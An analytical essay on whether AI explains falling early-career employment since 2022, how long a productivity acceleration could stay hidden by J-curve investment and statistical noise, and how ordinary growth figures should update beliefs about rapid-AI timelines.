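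The study's results on skills and pay are mixed. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found work slightly sooner than others, which is hard to explain if AI had made those skills worthless. But the extra pay associated with starting in a more exposed occupation fell by about 70%. Both results could partly reflect which students choose which courses and jobs.

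The decline began too early for AI to have started it, but a later cause, possibly AI, may have kept it going. The LinkedIn data on new jobs stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. In the Stanford payroll study, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI kept widening until June 2026.

### Interest rates and pandemic over-hiring

A trainee costs money now and becomes useful later, so companies have less reason to hire one when borrowing is expensive. Frank and colleagues found that the shrinking advantage of AI-exposed occupations closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. When they left interest rates out of their model, AI exposure seemed to have a large effect on claims after ChatGPT's release. Once they included interest rates, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and AI exposure explained less than 0.1% of the variation in claims.

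However, interest rates were much higher in every month after ChatGPT's release than in most months before it. Because the two changes happened almost together, a statistical model has little data with which to separate their effects.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that respond differently to interest rates. Higher rates should have done the most harm to many of the jobs less exposed to AI. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the decline in young people's employment almost unchanged, and the decline continued after rates stopped rising and began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office jobs.

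An estimate from the US Census Bureau falls between these results. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) calculates that unexpected changes in monetary policy up to 2023 could explain as much as a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. These changes didn't explain why hiring fell faster at the most AI-exposed firms than at others.

Over-hiring is a good explanation for part of the slump in technology. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A tax change that year also made developers more expensive, because companies had to deduct their salaries over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues mention the tax change as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

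Neither explanation applies to accountants or receptionists, and the decline in the payroll data is almost as large when technology firms are excluded. Demand for developers also seems to be recovering. According to SIEPR, job postings for developers grew faster than postings for other jobs in the year to July 2026. If over-hiring was the main problem, junior developers should benefit from this recovery too.

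### Remote work

New employees learn by asking questions and having someone look over their work, and both are harder from home. A company with remote teams may therefore prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have mistaken this effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

One study used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. By the end of that period, the junior share of new hires was about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. The occupations that suit remote work are mostly the ones exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

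To separate the two, Lambert and Schindler estimated the effect of each kind of exposure alone and then of both together. The table shows how much further the junior share of hires fell after 2022 in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher.

| Kind of exposure | Level of comparison | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Occupations within firms | −1.9 points | −1.6 points |
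| AI | Occupations within firms | −1.6 points | −0.5 points |
| Remote work | Occupations within states | −1.7 points | −1.4 points |
| AI | Occupations within states | −1.3 points | −0.4 points |

Adding remote work to the model removes most of the apparent AI effect, and in job advertisements it reverses the effect's sign. Most of the remote-work effect remains when AI is included. Lambert and Schindler tested whether errors in the AI exposure scores could have produced this pattern. They simulated data in which AI was the only real cause and made half the variation in the scores random noise. Even then, remote work wrongly appeared to be the cause in less than 5% of simulations.

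The study also tested the effect of remote work directly, by looking at what firms had done. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from junior workers by 1.0 to 1.3 points more than otherwise similar firms. The study could not test the effect of AI in the same way because no comparable data on AI adoption were available.

These estimates explain why the junior share fell further in some occupations than in others. They can't explain a fall common to all occupations, and that shared fall could account for much of the 8 to 11 points. The junior share also drops when firms hire more senior people. Entry-level hires fell by 14–29%, depending on the country, while senior hires rose by 5–21%.

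Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as their payroll data allowed, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied mostly on LinkedIn profiles rather than payroll records. The studies also classify workers differently, by age in the payroll study and by job titles and work histories in Lambert and Schindler's.

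Remote work can't fully explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. In the payroll data, the same pattern appears among jobs that people can't easily do from home. These include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, who are fairly exposed to AI but mostly work on site.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed post (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), makes an even stronger claim for remote work, estimating that it explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young college graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Their unemployment rose by almost a percentage point in occupations suited to remote work. In other occupations, the unemployment gap between younger and older graduates soon returned to normal after the pandemic.

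The 64% figure is a rough calculation, and the increase it covers is small. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025. The calculation also stops in 2024, so it can't explain later changes.

Emanuel and her coauthors have better evidence from inside a Fortune 500 company. The company hired fewer inexperienced people when it closed its offices in the pandemic, and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams spread across several locations. AI is unlikely to explain that difference between teams at the same company, although one company may not be typical.

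Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning, 2026) that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks that a machine can read. A manager who used to explain an assignment in person now types it in a message, which she could as easily send to an AI. If he is right, some of the decline required both causes and can't be neatly divided between them.

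### More graduates and fewer openings

A larger supply of graduates could raise their unemployment rate even if AI had no effect. But it can't explain why fewer young people work in occupations exposed to AI, which would happen only if employers wanted fewer young workers. If 120 graduates apply for 100 jobs, 20 don't get one, but employers still fill all 100.

Fewer openings explain the weak market for junior workers better than AI does. US companies have been hiring and firing unusually few people, which protects those who have jobs but hurts those looking for their first. The *Class of 2026* series from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers, calls the low hiring rate a major cause of graduates' difficulties.

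A general hiring slowdown could look like an effect of AI. Many electricians start work at 18, so they would already have jobs if a hiring freeze began when they were 22, but most financial analysts start after university, so the same freeze would keep new graduates out. The number of employed 22–25-year-olds would then fall more among financial analysts, who are more exposed to AI, even if employers cut hiring equally in both occupations.

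Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possibility and found a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. Different starting ages should matter much less in those groups, so a general slowdown probably isn't the full explanation.

EPI also notes that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. This is reasonable evidence of a broader problem, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect from AI, especially since graduates who can't find office jobs may compete with non-graduates for other work.

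### Studies that find little effect from AI

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to government records on workers and their employers. According to SIEPR, they found that AI had changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Frank and colleagues describe a second round of Danish data, in which chatbot use was almost universal at workplaces that supported it but still had no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users earned different amounts, but that difference existed before ChatGPT.

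American studies of workers of all ages have similar findings. SIEPR cites an October 2025 analysis by Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab as evidence that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI has been fairly stable. In SIEPR's own figures, the unemployment rate rose after 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic reached the same conclusion in March 2026, using a measure based partly on how people use Claude. Lichtenberg reported that the conclusion still held in McCrory's July update.

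Companies that buy AI have not generally shrunk. In a study of customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI. Growing firms may be more likely to buy new software, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. But it is evidence against the view that adopters are already replacing most of their staff.

Job advertisements are more direct evidence against the idea that AI hurts beginners first. Researchers at the New York Fed found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates, and that the decline began before ChatGPT, according to Frank and colleagues.

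Companies' own explanations are less reliable. Some blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Others cut staff to pay for AI investments, which makes AI a cause of the job losses even if it can't do the work those employees did.

Employers might also stop hiring because they expect AI to replace junior workers soon. Frank and colleagues describe the best evidence on this, an experiment in which researchers showed randomly chosen employers evidence of what AI can do. Those employers began to think AI could automate more office work, but they didn't change their hiring plans to match.

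### Government records and British firms

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* is the best reply to the claim that the decline appears only in private data. It uses records that link American workers to their employers, grouped by industry and state. In the 20% of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the 10 quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments. Like the payroll study, the paper attributes this mainly to a fall in hiring.

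Hiring fell suddenly in early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, which is a problem for the AI explanation because so few firms used AI that year. Employers could have cut hiring before adopting AI, but higher interest rates or the end of the hiring boom explain the drop at least as well. The records also show each worker's industry but not their occupation, so a bank's software developers and security guards count as equally exposed to AI.

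According to Lambert and Schindler, Klein Teeselink found a similar pattern in Britain, where firms whose staff did more AI-exposed work reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. But firms with many exposed workers can usually also operate remotely. When Lambert and Schindler compared occupations within regions, Britain was the only country where both AI and remote work predicted a lower junior share of hires.

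| Study | People or firms covered | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces | Employment, hours and earnings after AI adoption | No effect yet |
| Gimbel and colleagues | US workers of all ages | Employment by occupation | Fairly stable in exposed jobs |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | US workers of all ages | Unemployment by occupation | No relative rise in exposed jobs |
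| Frank and colleagues | US benefit claimants and graduates | Unemployment claims and first jobs | Decline began before ChatGPT |
| Tucker | US workers aged 22–24 | Hiring and employment by industry | Employment down 12% in the most exposed groups |
| Klein Teeselink | British firms | Employment by seniority | Declines at exposed firms, mostly in junior roles |

Most of these results are compatible, because the studies that find no effect mainly look at workers of all ages, and people aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of jobs in the payroll sample. The Danish study mainly compares people and workplaces that use AI with those that don't, so it could miss an effect on graduates who were never hired, or one that spread to every employer in an industry.

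### How hiring can fall without raising unemployment

Suppose that in a normal year, 50 of every 100 new graduates start AI-exposed jobs, 36 take other jobs, 10 continue studying or do not look for work, and 4 look for work without finding it. The unemployment rate excludes the group of 10, so it is 4 out of 90, or 4.4%.

The next year, employers hire only 40 graduates for exposed jobs, down 20% from 50. The unemployment rate then depends on what the other ten graduates do.

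| What the ten graduates do | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Not in labor force | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, before the fall | 50 | 36 | 10 | 4 | 4.4% |
| All take other jobs | 40 | 46 | 10 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Five take other jobs, five study | 40 | 41 | 15 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Five take other jobs, three study, two keep looking | 40 | 41 | 13 | 6 | 6.9% |
| All keep looking | 40 | 36 | 10 | 14 | 15.6% |

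Unemployment among recent graduates rose from about 4% to 5.6%, which is only one or two more unemployed people per 100 graduates. Hiring for jobs exposed to AI could still have fallen much more than that, if graduates found work elsewhere. In the payroll sample, less exposed jobs gained about four young workers for every six that exposed jobs lost, which suggests that many graduates did.

Unemployment figures for particular occupations are even less sensitive. The government's household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never worked has no occupation in these figures, and one who waited tables at university counts as a waiter. Even if all ten graduates kept looking for work, unemployment among programmers and accountants would barely change. The finding that unemployment hasn't risen faster in exposed occupations is good evidence against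 mass layoffs, but it is little evidence about entry-level hiring.

The graduates who take other jobs may still be worse off. Someone who trained as an accountant and works in a shop counts as employed, even if she earns less and learns nothing she can use in accounting.

### How much of the decline to credit to AI

The studies give only rough limits on AI's share. In the payroll data, adjusting for interest rates, remote work and education together reduces the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI from 18 points to 8, about 44% of its original size. The remaining gap is not statistically significant. In Lambert and Schindler's hiring data, about 30% of the apparent AI effect remains after adjusting for remote work, and this remaining effect is weak too. In their job advertisement data, none of the apparent effect remains.

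On this evidence, AI's share of the relative decline since 2022 could be from zero to about half. A reasonable middle estimate is a quarter to a third, which is about 5 or 6 points of the 19% kept-pace gap. The share could be higher if the adjustment for education removes part of AI's effect, or lower if unmeasured causes, such as the general hiring slowdown, explain what remains.

AI probably accounts for a larger share of the recent losses than of the early ones. By 2024 it was more capable and more firms were using it, while interest rates had stopped rising and the shift to remote work was several years old.

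Better data would record when each firm began using AI and for which tasks, along with its remote-work policy and the age and occupation of everyone it hired. Researchers could then compare office-based firms that adopted AI with those that didn't. If junior hiring fell only at the adopters, remote work could not be the reason. The records would also need to cover the whole economy, including start-ups.

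American employers already report each worker's pay to state governments every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. Adding occupation would fill a large gap in the data, though researchers would still need separate data on AI use.

Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell whether AI reduced junior hiring, because firms choose when to adopt AI, and some adopt it because they already plan to hire fewer juniors. The most convincing evidence would come from firms that got the same AI tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A software supplier could provide this evidence by giving a new AI agent to randomly chosen customers a year before the rest. If the first group then hired fewer juniors than the rest during that year, AI would be the likely cause.

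## How long could a real acceleration stay hidden in official statistics?

A one-percentage-point rise in US productivity growth could take four to nine years to stand out from ordinary quarterly swings, but a five-point rise would probably show within a year or two. The productivity J-curve can add to the delay, because it involves investment that official statistics don't count. Anyone who expects AGI soon can cite the J-curve to explain why measured growth still looks ordinary, so it matters how much growth the J-curve can conceal.

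### Investment missing from official output

The J-curve is a theory about general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that businesses get the full benefit of such a technology only after they have also paid for new procedures, new products and training. This "intangible investment" has lasting value, but little of it appears in company accounts or GDP.

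Suppose a wholesaler has 100 employees who fill 5,000 orders a week. It buys new software and takes six people off orders for a year to redesign its procedures and train everyone else. The other 94 fill 4,700 orders a week, so measured output per hour falls 6%, because statisticians count the six people's hours but not the value of the new procedures and training. The next year all 100 are back on orders and fill 5,500 a week. Measured output per hour rises 17%, although the real improvement over the two years is 10%.

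The same thing can happen to a whole economy. If h is uncounted investment as a share of measured output, true output is measured output multiplied by 1 + h. As long as h is fairly small, this gives a simple rule:

measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly rise in h

When hours of work are unchanged, the rule also applies to labor productivity. In the table, true growth rises from 2% to 4%, and h rises by 2 points a year for three years, levels off, and then falls.

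| Year | True growth | h at year's end | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 6 | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| 7 | 4% | 2% | 4% |

For three years, official figures would show no change in growth even though true growth had doubled. In years 5 and 6, they would overstate growth as businesses moved people from reorganization back to ordinary production. Official growth is wrong only when h, the share of output spent on uncounted projects, changes. If businesses always spent 10% of output on these projects, official output would be too low every year, but its growth rate would be correct.

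The hidden growth is real only if the projects turn out to be worth what they cost. If the wholesaler's new procedures fail, its output really did fall by 6% that year, as the official figure showed. So anyone who says the J-curve is hiding growth today is also predicting unusually strong measured growth later.

### The effect on TFP

A second error in TFP works in the opposite direction. Once the wholesaler's new procedures are in use, they help produce output, just as a machine would. Statisticians don't know this asset exists, so they attribute its contribution to TFP.

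For any one kind of investment, such as software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the two errors in a formula, which in simplified notation is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = u × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here s is counted investment as a share of output, and u is the number of uncounted dollars that accompany each counted dollar. Suppose s is 2% and u is 3. If investment grows by 50% a year and the capital stock by 25%, official TFP growth is too low by 3 × 0.02 × (0.50 − 0.25), or 1.5 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 10% while the stock still grows by 20%, and s and u are unchanged, official TFP growth is too high by 0.6 points. The error disappears once the two growth rates are equal.

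Nobody can observe u directly, so the paper estimates it from the stock market. If companies with an extra dollar of software are worth $10 more, the other $9 should reflect the training and reorganization that went with the software, along with the cost of disruption. The table gives the results from the 2018 version.

| Counted investment | Market value per counted dollar | Effect on TFP |
|---|---|---|
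| Research and development | About $2 to $3, estimated | Almost none, because spending has grown steadily for decades |
| Software | $10, assumed | True level 18% above the official one at the start of 2017, and the gap was growing |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | True level 4% above the official one at the end of 2016, and the gap was shrinking |

The paper bases the $10 on an earlier estimate of about $12, with a standard error of $4, because it had no company-level data on software or hardware. The correction is roughly proportional to u, so a figure of $5 would cut it by more than half. The method also assumes that investors value companies correctly. If software companies are worth more because they face little competition, or because their shares are overpriced, the estimate counts part of that extra value as hidden investment.

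The 2018 version of *The Productivity J-Curve* put true TFP 22% above the official level at the end of 2017. The published version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) lowered this to 15.9% for hardware and software. That is still a lot of output missing from the statistics, but it built up over decades.

### How much growth can stay uncounted

Hiding the same amount of growth every year requires h to keep rising. The next table starts with h at zero and shows how large it must become for measured growth to stay at 2%.

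| True growth | Growth hidden each year | h after one year | h after three years | h after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 point | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 4% | 2 points | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 7% | 5 points | 5% | 15% | 27% |

US nonfarm businesses produce roughly $25 trillion a year. For one percentage point of annual growth to stay hidden for three years, their uncounted investment would have to be about $750 billion a year higher by the third year, which equals the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That is a large increase, but it is conceivable if millions of office workers each spend a few hours a week learning to use AI and changing how they work.

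A five-point acceleration in productivity growth would be harder to hide. Uncounted investment would have to reach nearly $4 trillion a year after three years and almost $7 trillion after five, when about a fifth of everything businesses produced would be missing from official output. Managers would notice if a fifth of their staff and equipment was devoted to reorganization, and customers would notice shortages of other goods and services.

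The current investment boom shows how sensitive such estimates are to u. The four companies plan to spend about $340 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, which is 1.4% of nonfarm business output. If each extra dollar came with one dollar of uncounted investment by the companies or their customers, h would rise by 1.4 points and true productivity growth in 2026 would be about 3.5% instead of 2.1%. With nine uncounted dollars, the ratio the paper used for software, true growth would be almost 15%. That is implausibly high, so the software ratio can't apply to this year's data centers. The true ratio could be well below one, because a cloud company can build a data center long before its customers reorganize to use it.

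Brynjolfsson and his coauthors made a similar calculation for 2017. US growth had slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017, a difference worth $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies' measured AI investment that year was $26–39 billion, so AI could account for the shortfall if each measured dollar came with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for most of the earlier years. But unmeasured investment that held steady at $107 billion a year would have lowered measured growth only in the first year. To lower growth by the same amount again in 2018, it would have had to rise by roughly another $107 billion.

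Official output statistics can also miss the value of free or improved digital products, such as a chatbot that answers a medical question at no charge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Syverson, which found that such errors were important but probably too small to explain the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004.

### Electricity, computers and industrial AI

Steam-powered factories usually ran all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. The J-curve paper cites Paul David's 1990 history of electrification for the point that reinventing the factory layout took a generation.

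Redesigning a factory is a good example of intangible investment, but much of the delay in electricity's productivity gains came from slow adoption. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1919. Other sources supplied most factory power for most of those 20 years, so electricity produced little benefit that could have gone unmeasured in official statistics.

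Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, about two decades after businesses began to adopt computers, Robert Solow complained that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Hidden investment explains little of this paradox. The J-curve paper opens with Solow's remark, but in its estimates the gap between true and official TFP becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after he wrote.

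The 1990s also show that the J-curve does not always hide a boom. The table compares official TFP growth with the 2018 paper's estimates, which add the uncounted investment that went with research, software and hardware.

| Period | Official TFP growth | Adjusted TFP growth | Hidden growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.53% | 0.90 points |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.85% | 0.45 points |

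Official TFP growth was unusually strong from 1995 to 2004, even though businesses were making huge uncounted investments. Adjusting for those investments makes the later slowdown larger, at 1.68 points instead of 1.23, so they don't explain it. The hidden growth was probably smaller than the table indicates, because a later version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues puts the gap in TFP at the end of 2004 at 11.3%, compared with 15.9% in the version used here. Even on the higher estimates, the computer boom hid less than one point of growth a year. A hidden acceleration of five points would be more than five times as large.

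Some direct evidence supports a J-curve for AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software development, reports that Census Bureau data on individual businesses show short-run disruption after the adoption of industrial AI, followed by improvement at most firms. The early drop is useful evidence because slow adoption alone would not cause it. But industrial AI is quite different from the chatbots and agents now used in offices, so the disruption they cause may be shorter or longer.

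The same paper argues that AI-assisted programming is now at the bottom of its own J-curve. On this view, companies have bought coding tools but haven't yet developed good ways to specify what the AI should build and to check what it produces. That would fit Demirer and colleagues' finding that AI raised coding activity far more than releases of finished software.

But time spent checking AI-written code is an investment only if it produces something lasting, such as an automatic test that programmers can reuse. If people must review each new piece of code as carefully as the last, that time is a running cost and won't lead to a later surge in productivity.

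### Slow adoption hides nothing

Two accounting firms could each show no change in output per hour over three years. One has bought AI agents, and its staff spend a tenth of their time reorganizing work around the agents. If they spent that time on tax returns instead, the firm would complete many more. The other has let its staff use a chatbot and changed nothing else. The official figures understate the first firm's productivity but are right about the second's.

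A defender of early AGI dates could attribute flat statistics to uncounted investment or to slow adoption, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If uncounted investment is the cause, businesses should already be devoting a growing share of staff time to AI projects, and measured growth should rise above true growth when that share falls. If slow adoption is the cause, AI use should be low or superficial, and a later surge in growth isn't guaranteed. A company that reached AGI and kept it for its own research would be an extreme case of slow adoption, since there would be almost no gain elsewhere that the statistics could miss.

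Slow adoption fits the evidence so far better than large hidden investment does. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect of AI on their firms' productivity. Large hidden investment would normally lower measured productivity at the firms making it, and many executives should have noticed the drop. A survey that asked firms what share of paid hours went into training and reorganization for AI would measure h almost directly.

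### Noise in the quarterly figures

Even a gain that official output counts in full can be hard to see, because productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of March 2026, quarterly growth from 2023 to 2025 ranged from −0.9% to 5.2% at an annual rate. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, was about 2 percentage points. Those years were fairly calm, and growth would vary more in a period with a recession or a pandemic, so 3 points is a sensible cautious figure.

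Averaging several quarters reduces the noise. If s now stands for the standard deviation and n for the number of quarters, the standard error of the average is s/√n. By a common rule of thumb, a change is unlikely to be chance once it exceeds two standard errors. A rise of d points in growth reaches that level when:

n = (2s/d)²

With s at 2 and d at 1, n is 4², or 16 quarters.

| Rise in productivity growth | Quarters needed, s = 2 | Quarters needed, s = 3 |
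|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 (16 years) | 144 (36 years) |
| 1 point | 16 (4 years) | 36 (9 years) |
| 2 points | 4 | 9 |
| 4 points | 1 | 3 |

The time needed to detect an acceleration falls with the square of its size, so one four times as large takes a sixteenth as long to detect. Official figures are therefore a good test of enormous economic effects but a poor test of modest ones.

The calculation assumes that growth rises all at once and stays higher, that each quarter's error is independent of the last, and that the old average is exact. But the old average is also an estimate. If it comes from the 48 quarters between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, a one-point rise takes 24 quarters to detect instead of 16. A gradual rise would take longer still.

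Assuming that quarterly fluctuations are independent could make the estimated detection time too long or too short. If BLS overestimates output in one quarter and corrects itself in the next, the errors cancel and the average settles sooner. Recessions and recoveries can push productivity in the same direction for a year or more, so the average takes longer to settle.

The times in the table give only an even chance of detection, because random variation is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. Raising that chance to about five in six requires an expected rise of three standard errors, which takes 36 quarters for a one-point rise when s is 2. Repeating the test every quarter also produces more false alarms than the rule suggests.

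By this standard, chance alone could plausibly explain even the recent improvement in US productivity growth. Growth has been 0.7 points faster than in 2007–2019, but over only 27 quarters. The standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points if s is 2, or 0.7 points if s is 3, so the improvement is only 1 to 1.5 standard errors.

If growth rose at the start of 2027, there would be 12 quarters of data by the end of 2029, and the rise would have to be at least 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points to pass the test. If growth rose only at the start of 2029, there would be four quarters of data, and the rise would have to be at least 2 to 3 percentage points.

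### Revisions and falling response rates

The quarterly figures keep changing after their first release. The table compares the figures in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), as they stood in early September 2025, with those BLS published six months later.

| Quarter | Growth, September 2025 figures | Growth, March 2026 figures | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 2.1% | 3.7% | +1.6 points |
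| Q3 2024 | 2.9% | 3.7% | +0.8 points |
| Q4 2024 | 1.7% | 1.4% | −0.3 points |
| Q1 2025 | −1.8% | −0.9% | +0.9 points |
| Q2 2025 | 3.3% | 4.2% | +0.9 points |
| Average | 1.6% | 2.4% | +0.8 points |

The typical revision was 0.9 points, and most revisions went in the same direction, so averaging the five quarters removed little of the revision. In September 2025, estimated growth over this period was close to the weak pace of 2007–2019, but by March 2026 it had been revised to above the long-run average. This revision is larger than the entire improvement in growth since 2019, and it came from new data on output and hours rather than any change in the economy.

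BLS has also revised productivity growth down. Its first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025, published during the dispute over whether AI had already raised productivity, was 2.8%, and by its August 2026 release it had cut that to 1.6%. It then raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

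Revisions to narrower series can be even larger. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of 2024 productivity growth at nonfinancial corporations from 4.3% to 2.6%. That revision would have removed most of the evidence for an analyst who had taken the first figure as an early sign of AI.

Annual figures and long averages are steadier. The same January release left growth for 2024 in the nonfarm business sector at 2.8% and raised the average since the end of 2019 by only 0.1 points. But BLS has since raised its growth estimates to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. The 2025 estimate had been 2.1% in September.

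Falling response rates make the data less reliable. About 90% of eligible households answered the monthly household survey in the early 2010s, and fewer than 70% did in 2025. That drop raises the standard error by about 15%, which a larger sample could offset. Bias is a worse problem. If people who have just lost a job are more likely to move house or ignore the interviewer, unemployment will look too low however many households BLS contacts. BLS adjusts the results for the age, sex and race of those who answer, but it can't fully correct for differences it doesn't observe.

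Productivity statistics depend less on the household survey, because BLS takes most of its data on hours from a monthly survey of employers. Response rates to the employer survey have also fallen, but once a year BLS corrects the job totals with much more complete records. The March 2026 correction revised figures going back almost two years. A surge in productivity could therefore end before BLS had measured it accurately.

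### Recognizing the 1990s acceleration

The last large acceleration began around 1995, when US labor productivity growth rose by roughly 1.5 points. The formula above implies that it should have taken 8 quarters to detect if s was 2, or 16 if s was 3. The second estimate puts detection at the end of 1999, close to the actual date.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected in 1996 that official figures were missing a rise in productivity. But two of the best-known studies crediting computers with much of the improvement, one by Jorgenson and Stiroh and the other by Oliner and Sichel, came out in 2000. Part of the delay came from uncounted investment in software, which BEA began to include only in late 1999. Including it raised BEA's estimates of growth for earlier years.

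Economists might recognize an AI acceleration sooner than they recognized the one in the 1990s, because many are looking for it and have payroll and company data that didn't exist then. They can use those data to see where productivity is rising and whether AI is the likely cause, but the national total will still be noisy.

### Uncounted investment and noise together

Uncounted investment makes the visible rise smaller, so the rise takes longer to separate from noise. In the table's scenario, true productivity growth rises at the start of 2027 and h increases until the end of 2029. The calculations use the two-standard-error rule with s between 2 and 3 and leave out revisions.

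| True rise in growth | Hidden each year | Visible rise, 2027–2029 | When the rise passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | None | 1 point | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| 2 points | None | 2 points | End of 2027 to early 2029 |
| 2 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | Not before h levels off in 2030 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 3 points | Mid-2027 to end of 2027 |

In the third row, h reaches about 4.5% of output, or more than $1 trillion a year. A reorganization of that size would be possible if most large companies were rebuilding their offices around AI at the same time. Once h leveled off, the full two-point rise would become visible, and it would pass the test four to nine quarters later, between the end of 2030 and early 2032. True productivity growth could therefore double from its long-run average and still look normal in official statistics for the rest of this decade.

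The five-point rise would pass the test within a year, even if the statistics missed two of those points. Waiting for the main revisions might add another year. A rise this large could look ordinary until 2030 only if the statistics missed almost all of it for three years, with businesses' uncounted investment reaching nearly $4 trillion a year by the end.

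## How much should ordinary statistics lower confidence in insider timelines?

If US growth averages an ordinary 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, someone who expected rapid AI progress to bring 10% growth throughout that period should almost give up on the idea, while someone who expected it to bring 3% or 4% should change their mind much less. The size of the update depends more on how much, and how soon, a person expects AI to affect the economy than on when they expect AGI.

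### Updating on growth of 2.5%

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, an average probability of 14%. The institute pooled their growth forecasts for 2025–2029, combining each economist's uncertainty with the disagreement among them. The middle 80% of the pooled forecast runs from 1.21% to 6.42% in the rapid scenario, and from 0.73% to 4.56% with no assumption about AI.

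Suppose both forecasts follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. The middle 80% of a normal curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide, which gives the standard deviation s. The height of the curve at any point shows how strongly the forecast predicted growth close to that figure:

height = e^(−z²/2) ÷ (2.51 × s)

Here z is the distance from the middle of the curve in standard deviations.

| Step | Rapid scenario | No assumption about AI |
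|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 3.82% | 2.65% |
| Standard deviation, s | 5.21 ÷ 2.56 = 2.03 | 3.83 ÷ 2.56 = 1.49 |
| Distance of 2.5% from the middle, z | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Height at 2.5% | 0.159 | 0.266 |

The forecast with no assumption about AI already includes the rapid scenario at its 14% weight, so the new probability is:

14% × 0.159 ÷ 0.266 = 8%

Applying this to someone with different beliefs requires the curve's height when AI progress is not rapid. Subtracting the rapid scenario's contribution and dividing by the remaining probability gives (0.266 − 0.14 × 0.159) ÷ 0.86, or 0.283.

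Now suppose someone gives rapid AI even odds and expects it to bring 10% growth, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Growth of 2.5% is 2.5 standard deviations below that, where the curve's height is 0.0058. The new probability of rapid AI is 0.0058 ÷ (0.0058 + 0.283), or about 2%.

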